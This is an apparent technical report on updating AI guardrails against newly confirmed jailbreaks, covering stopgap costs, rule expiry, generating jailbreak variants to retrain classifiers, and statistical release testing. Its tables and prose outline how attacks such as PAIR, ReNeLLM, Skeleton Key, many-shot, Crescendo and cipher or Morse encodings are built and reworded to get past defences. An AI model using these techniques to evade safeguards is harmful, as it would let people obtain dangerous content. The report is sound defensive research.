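The wrong reports in these tests were random. An attacker could instead file several false reports that all support allowing the same thing. LiSA lets a team set a higher threshold for rules that allow requests, and at 0.8 such a rule would need 13 uncontradicted reports. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their short simulations didn't show how well this option works.

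LiSA also leaves some adaptation lag, because its memory changes only at the daily refresh and a report waits half a day on average. It depends on user reports, which rarely reveal jailbreaks, so it is best suited to wrongful refusals and to leaks that the affected people notice. The team would have to enter confirmed jailbreaks itself. The simulated requests didn't change in response to the guardrail, so the results may overstate how well LiSA works against persistent attackers.

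### One jailbreak, hour by hour

The phishing jailbreak in the earlier example causes $544 of harm a day. Suppose it is a role-play template that people copy from a public forum. As before, the team counts a blocked harmless request as a 10-cent loss. It counts a harmless request sent to an older model as a 2-cent loss. Each measure in the table replaces the one above it.

| Hours after confirmation | Measure | Harm per day | Loss to harmless users per day | Total per day |
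| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | $544 | $0 | $544 |
| 1 | Suspend the accounts that used the template | $435 | $0 | $435 |
| 3 | Send requests for business emails to an older model | $54 | $300 | $354 |
| 8 | Block the template with a pattern rule | $109 | $200 | $309 |
| 30 | Give the classifier a written rule and ten examples | $82 | $30 | $112 |
| 240 | Retrain the classifier | $27 | $5 | $32 |

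The suspensions help only briefly because users open new accounts. The older model is a good stopgap here because the template rarely worked on it in the team's tests. But the switch affects 15,000 harmless requests a day, so the team ends it once the pattern rule is live. The team doesn't lower the threshold. Doing so would stop 60% of the attempts but block 8,000 harmless requests a day, and the total cost of $1,018 would be higher than the cost of doing nothing.

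Harm and losses total about $1,400 over the ten days before the retrained classifier goes live, compared with $5,440 without any stopgap. About $980 of the $1,400 falls between hours 30 and 240, so the team would gain more from improving the written rule than from saving an hour on the first day.

A more severe jailbreak justifies using a broader stopgap for longer. If each successful attack did 100 times as much harm, the older model would be the best temporary measure, costing $5,740 a day compared with $8,190 for the written rule. The team should then keep using the older model until the retrained classifier is ready.

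The team can use the same figures to decide when to retire a stopgap. It removes a rule when the harm that only that rule would prevent is smaller, in dollars, than the value of the harmless requests it blocks. At hour 30, the written rule stops 85% of the attempts by itself. Keeping the pattern rule as well would prevent at most another $82 of harm a day but block $200 worth of harmless requests, so the team removes it. At hour 240, with the retrained classifier in place, the written rule would prevent only $27 of additional harm and block $30 worth of harmless requests, so the team removes it as well.

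A stopgap can also stop being worthwhile before its replacement is ready. The pattern rule is worth keeping only while it blocks at least 37% of the attempts (200 / 544). If people reword the template and the share it blocks falls from 80% to 30%, the team should rewrite or remove the rule.

The team can measure what a rule still adds by running it in shadow mode for a few days and counting what it would have blocked. Every stopgap should have an expiry date from the start, so that someone has to look at this count. For a dangerous subject, the date should trigger a review instead of automatic removal, because if retraining is delayed, removing the rule could let the attack work again.

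### When temporary rules stay too long

A broad stopgap is easier to retire if its owner has planned a replacement. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It released a narrower classifier 59 days later. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic wants to open those subjects to approved researchers, but it can't end that part of the stopgap until it has a way to check who is asking.

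Small rules can cause a similar loss when nobody removes them. Suppose a team adds 7.5 rules a month, one for each new threat, and each rule wrongly blocks one in 2,000 harmless requests. If every rule lasts a month, about 7.5 are in force at once, and together they block 0.4% of harmless requests. If the team never removes any, it has 90 rules after a year, and together they block about 4.4% of harmless requests, assuming their errors are independent, even though each rule passed its own test.

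Rules can also conflict. One might block emails that ask for passwords, while another, added after complaints, permits fake phishing emails for staff training. A request can match both, so the outcome depends on which rule the system applies first. *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that creates rules for coding agents, uses a format that makes such conflicts easier to see. Each rule lists when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work it covers. In this format, the staff-training exception would be part of the password rule, so a reviewer would see both together. Each rule also links to the evidence behind it. A stopgap would need another field for its expiry date.

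*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) recommends periodic reviews in which a more specific rule replaces an overlapping general one. This may suit coding advice, but in a safeguard it could let through attacks that only the general rule covered. The team should retest old attacks before merging rules. It also shouldn't expect a classifier to resolve conflicts between rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that guard models that read a policy were competitive only at the simplest level, and that their performance collapsed on levels with dependent rules and unfamiliar policy frameworks.

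Some systems reduce the pile-up automatically. *Lattice* (2026) tests its rules on simulated conversations, then deletes, loosens, tightens or combines them according to the errors. LiSA rebuilds its rules from all past reports at every refresh, which merges duplicates, but old reports never expire. Its rule about sharing public information ended with 170 supporting reports and two contradicting ones. If the company then changed its policy, that rule would fail the confidence check only after more than 100 contradicting reports, although local rules might correct some errors sooner. After a policy change, a team should therefore delete the reports that reflect the old policy.

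Another risk is that a later update can reactivate an old rule that was switched off but not deleted. In July 2025, an update to the code behind the chatbot Grok brought back instructions that its developers had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. The developers then removed the old code. A team that retires a rule should delete it from the running system and keep a copy only in its version history.

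## Retraining the safeguard on a new attack

Retraining gives a more lasting fix than a stopgap, but a classifier usually learns from thousands of labelled examples, and a team that has just confirmed a jailbreak may have only one. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues had a language model write the missing examples. Anthropic adopted their method in 2025, and Sangfor uses a similar method to prepare a retrained guardrail in about a day.

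### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Many jailbreaks combine a harmful request with a disguise that also works for other requests. To generate variants, Peng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B one observed jailbreak and a new harmful request. The model summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the new request. If the original asked for a bomb recipe as part of a film script, a variant might ask for help with identity theft as part of another script. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each kind of attack.

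The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. When the researchers retrained a classifier on a single example of each attack, repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 variants of each attack, about 1.3% did. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%.

Many of the variants were faulty. In one case, the model was supposed to write a variant about making a bomb, but it wrote a request for instructions to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The size of the training set suggests that the researchers kept nearly every variant, and so labelled some harmless requests as jailbreaks. The method still worked, but a classifier trained on such data may learn to block any request that uses the same disguise, even a harmless one.

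### Familiar and altered attacks

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to compare ways of using the variants. It covers three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind the same input classifier, Llama Guard 2. The defences learn from a few successful examples of six kinds of attack. The benchmark then tests them on new attacks in the same form and in an altered form that represents what attackers might try after a fix.

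| Attack | Form the defences learned from | Altered form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | A model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Also dictates how the answer begins |
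| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually to a forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

The researchers tested five defences.

| Defence | How it uses the variants |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them and on an equal number of harmless requests |
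| Embedding classifier | Trains a small separate classifier on the prompts' embeddings |
| Retrieved examples | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar jailbreaks alongside each request |
| Pattern rules | Has a language model write rules that match the jailbreaks but no known harmless request |
| Protective instructions | Adds a reminder of the main model's principles to the user's request |

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. Using one example of each attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. If 48% of attempts had succeeded before fine-tuning, fewer than 0.2% of familiar attacks and fewer than 3.2% of altered ones would succeed afterwards.

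The exact factor of 240 is uncertain because it depends on very few successful attacks. The familiar test applied six attacks to 100 harmful requests on three models, for at most 1,800 attempts, so a 240-fold reduction leaves no more than seven successes.

Pattern rules also did well on familiar attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from one example of each, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned classifier did. A rule describes the text of an attack, which an attacker can change while keeping the strategy. For example, a rule that matches long runs of numbers will catch a request written in number codes but not one written in Morse code.

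All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, and fine-tuning increased these refusals the least. The researchers had adjusted the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their previous level. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had trained on similar requests. A team that copies the method should test it on harmless requests from another source.

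The altered attacks also came from a list that the researchers had prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the retrained classifier and look for its weaknesses.

### Rapid response at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 at its launch in May 2025. They included classifiers covering biological weapons, which Anthropic planned to reinforce against new jailbreaks "within days to weeks" by generating variants of the jailbreaks and retraining. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to fix jailbreaks promptly, and the company cites the research on variants as an important reason to believe it can.

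Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written to attack earlier classifiers. The company split the prompts by date, retrained the classifier on variants generated from the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker would need about 130 attempts for a 50% chance of success, compared with six before.

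Splitting by date makes the test more realistic because the newer prompts can include techniques that the older ones lack. However, the testers wrote all the prompts before the retrained classifier existed, so they could not adapt their attacks to it.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic says a response that only adjusts existing classifiers takes one to ten days, so training accounts for very little of the delay. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

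The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless requests. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would reduce these false positives. The increase supports the concern about WildChat that a classifier can seem fine on everyday conversations and still get worse for specialists.

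In the same document, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By the earlier formula for the share of time a jailbreak stays open, L / (L + F), if each fix takes five days, the next public jailbreak must take at least 20 to 45 days to appear after each fix.

In a later example of retraining on one reported technique, Anthropic trained a classifier in June 2026 to restore Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say whether it generated variants of the technique to train the classifier.

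### Retraining on every unusual prompt

Peng's method starts after someone has identified a jailbreak. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate identification too. The work was done with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot.

The guardrail is a version of GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. For each prompt, the system measures how far the model's internal representation is from the average representations of safe and unsafe prompts in the training data. A prompt that is farther from both averages than 99% of the training prompts triggers an update. Each update uses one prompt and takes 0.6 seconds. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

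The researchers tested the guardrail on ten published kinds of jailbreak. It typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind, though the hardest took 38. Prompts in Zulu and in Base64, a text encoding, were among the slowest to learn. LoRA, a lighter training method, helped preserve the guardrail's performance on ordinary prompts. Its F1 on them stayed at about 85 with LoRA but fell to 80 when the researchers updated all the weights.

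These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice, because every Zulu prompt in the test was harmful. The guardrail could have achieved a perfect score by blocking everything written in Zulu, including harmless prompts. The same applies to the other nine kinds of attack.

A second problem is that most unusual prompts in live traffic are harmless. The reported figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. In the earlier example, with ten new jailbreaks among a million daily conversations, it would also flag about 35,000 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues don't describe a step for a person or another model to decide which flagged prompts are attacks. If the system learned to treat them all as attacks, it would start to refuse unusual but harmless requests, and a malicious user could cause this by sending odd prompts.

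### How Sangfor builds its training data

Sangfor keeps people at the start of the process for this reason. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), has updated the company's guardrail since April 2026. Ming and colleagues write that human confirmation keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison.

A round begins with the description and the 30 or more examples that Sangfor's security team prepares for each confirmed threat. The description has to define what counts as the threat. The one for classical Chinese, for example, excludes modern text with a few archaic words.

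Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Sangfor uses three models, partly because a single model refuses too many requests to write harmful text.

When the threat is a new form, the models use the examples to derive rules for rewriting requests, such as replacing modern words with classical ones or naming something through a historical allusion. They apply these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff have already labelled. A harmful request remains harmful after the rewriting, so the new version keeps the original's label. The system discards a rewritten request if it could pass for a question about history or literature.

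The pool has no suitable requests for new content, such as gambling, so the models imitate the examples instead. The harmless half then consists entirely of near misses, such as a question about how banks detect illegal gambling payments, because a guardrail trained on unrelated harmless requests could score well by blocking every mention of gambling.

The system checks each example's format and label. To check the label, it turns the security team's description into instructions for a judge model, since a general question such as "Is this harmful?" gives poor results on borderline examples. Across the whole batch, examples of a new form must cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20% to 30% of the harmless examples must be near misses. Anything that fails goes back for repair. These checks address the faulty variants that Peng's team left in its data, although Ming and colleagues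 don't report how many wrong labels still get through.

### Training on the guardrail's own mistakes

SESG then selects the examples that are hard for the deployed guardrail. The guardrail classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less, and as easy otherwise.

The system keeps every hard example and some of the easy ones. Suppose the guardrail misses most requests for help with gambling, and 1,200 of the 2,000 harmful examples are hard for it, compared with only 400 of the 2,000 harmless ones. For the harmful examples, where the guardrail does worse, the system adds one easy example for every four hard ones, or 300. For the harmless examples, it adds one for every two, or 200. The final set has 1,500 harmful and 600 harmless examples.

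The easy examples keep the guardrail from overcorrecting. If it trained only on its mistakes, which here are mostly missed harm, it might start blocking harmless requests too. The percentages that Ming and colleagues report for the real gambling round correspond to these counts:

| Training examples used | Number | Harmful missed, of 357 | Harmless blocked, of 399 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole batch | 4,000 | 11 | 8 |
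| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 |
| Hard examples, with the two shares of easy ones swapped | 2,980 | 12 | 32 |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 4 | 6 |

Leaving out the easy examples clearly hurt performance. Training on SESG's selection worked slightly better than training on the whole batch, but the difference is only nine mistakes in 756 requests and could disappear in another training run. The more certain benefit is that each round adds fewer examples to the training data, which matters because Sangfor reuses them in every later round.

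### Retraining from the base model and the release gate

SESG trains each new version of the guardrail from the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of continuing to train the deployed one. It uses the data kept from every round so far, which covers old threats as well as the new one. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result without affecting later versions. The drawback is that the training data grows with every threat.

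The system then measures the new version's F1 on the new threat and on each earlier one, and decides what to do next.

| Result | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| Anything else | Corrective training |

The corrective training uses reinforcement learning. The guardrail classifies each training example several times, and a program rewards correct verdicts and penalizes wrong ones, with a larger penalty for missed harm than for a false positive. Examples that the guardrail still often gets wrong carry more weight in training. The system then tests the retrained guardrail against the same limits. If retraining for a threat fails these tests twice, the security team takes over.

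Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed corrective training. It raised F1 on classical Chinese from 92.7 to 96.7 and on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. In the role-play round, it also improved the scores on all four earlier threats but lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests in mathematical symbols, which the guardrail hadn't yet trained on. Corrective training can therefore weaken a guardrail against attacks that nobody has reported.

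The gate relies on F1 alone, which is a weakness. The role-play test set has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless requests. A guardrail that caught every harmful request could wrongly block 132 of the harmless ones, or 21%, and still have an F1 of 95. Sangfor's guardrail blocked only 1.7% of the harmless requests, but the gate didn't require this. A team that builds a similar gate should set separate limits for missed harmful requests and false positives.

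### A time budget for one round

Ming and colleagues give approximate times for each stage.

| Stage | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| People confirm the threat and prepare the description and examples | 2 |
| Models write about 4,000 examples | 5 |
| The system checks and selects the examples | 3 |
| Training on eight H100 chips | 6 |
| **Total for an ordinary round** | **16** |
| Corrective training, if needed | 8 |
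| **Total with corrective training** | **24** |

Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Staff labelled examples by hand, trained the guardrail, reviewed its mistakes and repeated the cycle, usually several times. Ming and colleagues say that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time. That is true if an ordinary SESG round, which takes 16 hours, is compared with the slowest manual one, which took 90, but a round with corrective training takes 24 hours, or 60% of the fastest manual time of 40 hours.

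Besides these hours, the adaptation lag includes the time before anyone notices the attack, the release review, and the rollout to customers. In the example of the 28-day lag, the team took two days to prepare the fix. Cutting that to 16 hours would not have shortened the lag, because the fix would still have waited for the release on March 28.

SESG improves capacity more than speed. Sangfor's manual process could handle at most four threats a month, while about 7.5 arrived, so the backlog kept growing. If SESG rounds ran back to back and each took 24 hours, the system could handle 30 a month. The queueing formula then gives a mean delay of 1 / (30 − 7.5) = 0.044 months, or about 1.3 days. Release reviews would have to keep up. According to Ming and colleagues, the speed at which threats surface and pass review now limits Sangfor's updates.

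### Results on Sangfor's six threats

The table shows F1 on the six threats in the order SESG handled them. For comparison, the last column gives the scores Ming and colleagues obtained with AdaptiveGuard.

| Threat | Before the first round | After the threat's own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
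| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The safeguard's performance on each threat improved sharply in the round devoted to it and stayed close to that level afterwards. The researchers got similar results when they repeated all six rounds on three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

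AdaptiveGuard came fairly close on the three new forms of request but never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation. False safety advice, such as telling someone to switch on a fan during a gas leak, reads like any other sentence, so the detector didn't flag it and AdaptiveGuard didn't retrain. The detector did flag some of the gambling requests. The comparison favored AdaptiveGuard in one respect, because its detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples on the four threats it detected, but the researchers let it train on all of them.

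Training Sangfor's guardrail on one threat did little to prepare it for the next. After five rounds of retraining, its F1 on requests in mathematical symbols had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. In 2025, Anthropic expected repeated fixes to make its classifiers more robust over time, because training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against new ones. But Sangfor's results suggest that a team can't count on this when the new attack looks very different from the old ones.

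Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that the guardrail had to learn. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training language models. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so the examples were poor, and the round failed twice. Generating more examples wouldn't have helped, so a team in this position needs speakers of the language to write or correct them, which brings back much of the slow manual work.

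SESG also handles only single requests, or one request with its answer. Ming and colleagues explain that nearly all of Sangfor's traffic takes this form. SESG therefore can't train the guardrail against attacks like Crescendo, which spread a harmful request over several messages. Variant generation isn't inherently limited to single requests, since Peng's team generated whole conversations.

### How far the test scores can be trusted

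Sangfor built the system, defined each threat, and chose and labelled the test cases. The researchers kept the 30 or more starting examples out of the test sets, so the guardrail couldn't score well just by memorizing them. But a high score shows mainly that the guardrail learned Sangfor's definition of the threat, and another company might define gambling or political misinformation differently.

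The choice of cases may also exaggerate the improvement. Sangfor took harmful requests that its guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, then added near misses where it had too few cases. An old guardrail will do worse on its known mistakes than on typical traffic.

Outsiders can check the labels in Sangfor's nine published test sets and try other guardrails on them. Some of the sets are small. The one for misinformation about physical harm has 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases. Even if a guardrail blocked none of those 56, it could still wrongly block as many as 5% of similar harmless requests.

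Three of the nine sets are more independent because they use attack methods published by other researchers. After six rounds, the guardrail's F1 was 94.0 on classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on symbolic logic. These sets contain only harmful requests, so F1 can't reveal over-blocking, and it makes the share of missed attacks look smaller than it is. The scores correspond to miss rates of about 11%, 6% and 14%, down from 40%, 30% and 44% before the first round.

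The researchers also tracked six public benchmarks to see whether the guardrail was getting worse at its general task. Its final F1 was higher than at the start on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. Partway through, the gambling round lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 77.8 to 73.8. The release gate checks only the new threat and the earlier ones, so it would have allowed a drop of any size on that benchmark.

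### How small losses can add up

The gate compares each version only with the previous one, so a guardrail could lose 5 points on an old threat in every round and still pass. F1 on classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first round. Losing 5 points in each of five more rounds would have lowered it to 71.7, slightly below its level before SESG started.

It fell by at most 1.4 points and then recovered, probably because the guardrail trained on the old examples again each time. But six rounds is a short test for SESG, which would complete 84 rounds in a year at 14 threats every two months. An average loss of half a point per round would be too small to notice in any one round, but would add up to 42 points over the year.

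A team can prevent this by comparing each new version's score on each threat with the best score so far instead of the latest one. For example, it could block a release if F1 on any earlier threat is more than 2 points below its best. The test sets must be large enough to detect such a drop. On Sangfor's gambling set, a 2-point drop means about 14 mistakes on top of the usual 10, which would be easy to notice. On the physical harm set, it means only about five more, so a few unlucky cases could block a good release or hide a real decline.

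## Testing and releasing an update quickly

A retrained classifier or a new rule can stop the attack it was made for and still be unfit for release. It may miss reworded versions of the attack, reopen an old weakness or block harmless requests. The team has to check for these faults quickly, because the attack keeps working until the update is released.

### Six checks before release

The table shows what a team might test before it releases a fix for the classical-Chinese request for explosives.

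| Check | Example | Fault it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported attack | The original request, sent many times | The fix doesn't work |
| Reworded variants | Other harmful requests in classical Chinese, with different allusions | The fix covers only the reported text |
| Earlier attacks | Role-play jailbreaks fixed months ago | The fix weakened an older protection |
| Harmless lookalikes | A question about an old poem on fireworks | The fix blocks the style instead of the harm |
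| Ordinary traffic | Recent customer requests of every kind | The fix blocks something nobody thought of |
| Response time | The same requests at peak load | The safeguard has become too slow |

If a fix blocks only the reported wording, most of the lag remains. GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes how companies responded to reports of biased answers. They often fixed the exact case reported within hours, but changing a few words brought the bias back. People who tried the published example and got a normal answer could conclude that the problem was a one-off. A jailbreak fixed this way could still work for anyone who reworded the prompt.

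The same post says that fixing one problem often undid the fix for another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in a controlled experiment. The detector it tested compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on 1,600 stored examples. On Llama 3, the detector caught 0.2% of the prompts from SAA, a family of attacks that add a suffix to the request. Replacing 200 of the stored examples with SAA prompts raised detection of the SAA test prompts to 100%, but it lowered the average detection rate on the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%, a loss that testing only SAA would have missed. On another model, Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA as well, and detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

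Harmless requests that look harmful need a separate test because ordinary traffic contains few of them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) subtracted the share of harmless requests a guard blocked from the share of harmful requests it blocked. For one guard, the difference was 87 points when the harmless requests were ordinary but 22 points when they were deliberately difficult. For another guard, it was 80 and 71 points. The additional false positives from Anthropic's June fix for Fable 5 were also harmless requests that looked harmful.

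A perfect score on harmless requests can also mean that the safeguard isn't working. When the same study put requests into images, two guards that read only text blocked none of the 200 harmless requests and none of the 100 harmful ones. Every test run should therefore include some harmful requests that the safeguard is known to block.

### How many requests to test

Suppose an attack still gets through in a share p of attempts. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a clean test, known as the 95% upper bound. For small values it is approximately

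p = 3 / n.

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the team can say with 95% confidence that under 1% of such attacks get through. If the safeguard blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests, the team can say with the same confidence that it wrongly blocks under 0.1%. One successful attack would raise the first bound to about 1.6%, and one wrongly blocked request would raise the second to about 0.16%. For a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking even 0.1% means refusing 10,000 of them daily.

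Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number for the 1% bound as 299 and stresses two conditions. The test requests have to resemble what the safeguard will face, and the trials have to be approximately independent. Rewordings of one jailbreak often succeed or fail together, so they count for less than their number suggests. If the team tests equal groups of m rewordings, the effective number of trials is

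n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 30 jailbreaks, 10 rewordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55. A clean test then supports only "under 5.5% get through".

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports 141 trials in which the target event never occurred. If the trials were independent, this would put an upper bound of 2.65% on the event's rate. But they came from only nine setups, so the paper corrected the bound to between 8.8% and 41.7%, depending on the correlation between trials.

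A team can avoid the problem by starting from 300 unrelated harmful requests and testing one randomly chosen variant of each. If none of the 300 escapes detection, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the upper bound as 1.22% at a stricter confidence level of 97.5%. This bound applies only to the kinds of variant that the team's generator produces.

A test on harmless requests will usually reject a good update if it allows no wrongful blocks. A safeguard that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests is well within a limit of 0.1%, but it has a 78% chance of blocking at least one of 3,000 test requests. A larger test that allows some wrongful blocks works better. If the team uses 20,000 requests and allows up to 12 wrongful blocks, a safeguard with a true rate of 0.05% passes 79% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% passes only 4% of the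 time. The larger test takes little extra staff time because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so people need to read only the requests that the new version blocked.

This kind of test is impractical for very rare failures. To show that an attack gets through less than once in 100,000 attempts, a team would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success. Kaur argues that below some rate, no test set of practical size can provide enough evidence, and that skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt. Suppose a tester would break a badly fixed safeguard 90% of the time and a well-fixed one 10% of the time. If the tester fails to break the safeguard, the odds that the fix is bad fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 results with no harmful response to get equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

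Those rates are illustrative, and a team would have to estimate the rates for its own tester. It could ask the tester to attack several old versions without saying which ones have a known weakness. A tester who breaks all of them, or none, can't help the team judge a new fix.

### Detection at a realistic false-positive rate

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless request. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure covers every threshold, including many that would block too much traffic to be usable.

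AUROC can be misleading because it doesn't show which side of a chosen threshold an attack will fall on. In an experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector for Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA attacks and 0.936 on PAIR, one of the attacks that Peng and colleagues used. When the threshold was set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 77% of the PAIR attacks but only 11% of the SAA attacks, most of which scored just below the threshold. It caught all the SAA attacks when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

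The threshold also depends on the harmless prompts used to set it. Many teams use curated collections of tidy instructions. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this, aiming to block 5% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of those from real users, depending on the model. For Llama 2, much of the detector's apparent strength came from blocking too much. It caught 96.5% of attacks but blocked 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. After the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts, those rates fell to 57.0% and 5.4%.

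The researchers tested four detectors of this general kind. At a false-positive target of 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though one had a mean AUROC of 0.962. A 1% false-positive rate would still mean 100,000 mistaken refusals a day on the service with ten million requests.

These were small, older models, and the result doesn't mean that low false-positive rates are unattainable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic system with the 0.05% refusal rate, which combines signals from inside the model with a separate classifier. The company's previous system refused 0.38% of live traffic. On ten million requests, the newer one would refuse 5,000 instead of 38,000. A team should report the false-positive rate on its own traffic alongside the share of each kind of attack that the safeguard catches at the same threshold.

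### How Uber promotes a new policy

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber releases changes to the guardrail on its customer-facing AI agents. Each agent has a written policy that lists what to allow and block in users' requests and the agent's answers. A language model reads the policy with every message, so an update usually changes the lists and requires no retraining.

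To update a policy, a developer clones it and edits the copy, leaving the live version unchanged. The team then tests the copy on three sets of examples: a "golden" set of clear cases that every version must get right, an adversarial set of jailbreaks and borderline requests, and a production set drawn from live traffic. Each set covers a gap in the others, since live traffic contains few attacks and testing on attacks shows little about how the policy handles ordinary users' requests.

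The copy has to meet limits for security, usefulness, reliability and response time that the team set in advance. The team keeps the examples that prompted the change out of the test sets, along with near-duplicates and other messages from the same attack campaign. Otherwise it would be testing the policy on cases the policy was written to handle.

After a person has reviewed the results, the new policy runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team compares its verdicts with those of the active policy. If the two policies judge a million requests and disagree on 600, the team can see what the update changes by reading only those 600.

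A disagreement between two policies doesn't show which one is wrong, and if both make the same mistake, they won't disagree. Uber therefore has a stronger model judge production examples without seeing the guardrail's verdict. People then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

Shadow mode can be quick on a busy service. At ten million requests a day, 20,000 requests arrive in about three minutes, though a team should wait longer to include users in other time zones. A service with 10,000 requests a day would need two days to collect the same number.

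If the new policy does well in shadow mode, Uber lets it block requests for a limited share of traffic, then makes it the active version. Policies are configuration files, separate from the software that runs the model, so the team can stop the rollout and restore the old policy without reinstalling anything.

Pal and colleagues used 2,000 test messages for four imaginary agents, such as a banking assistant, to measure the effect of changing the policy. Out-of-scope requests are harmless in themselves but unrelated to the agent's job.

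| Policy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope requests blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of what to allow | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Revised list plus a list of what to block | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The last policy blocked the most attacks but more than doubled wrongful blocks. A release rule based only on blocked attacks would have selected it. This is another reason to use separate limits, which Sangfor's release gate lacks.

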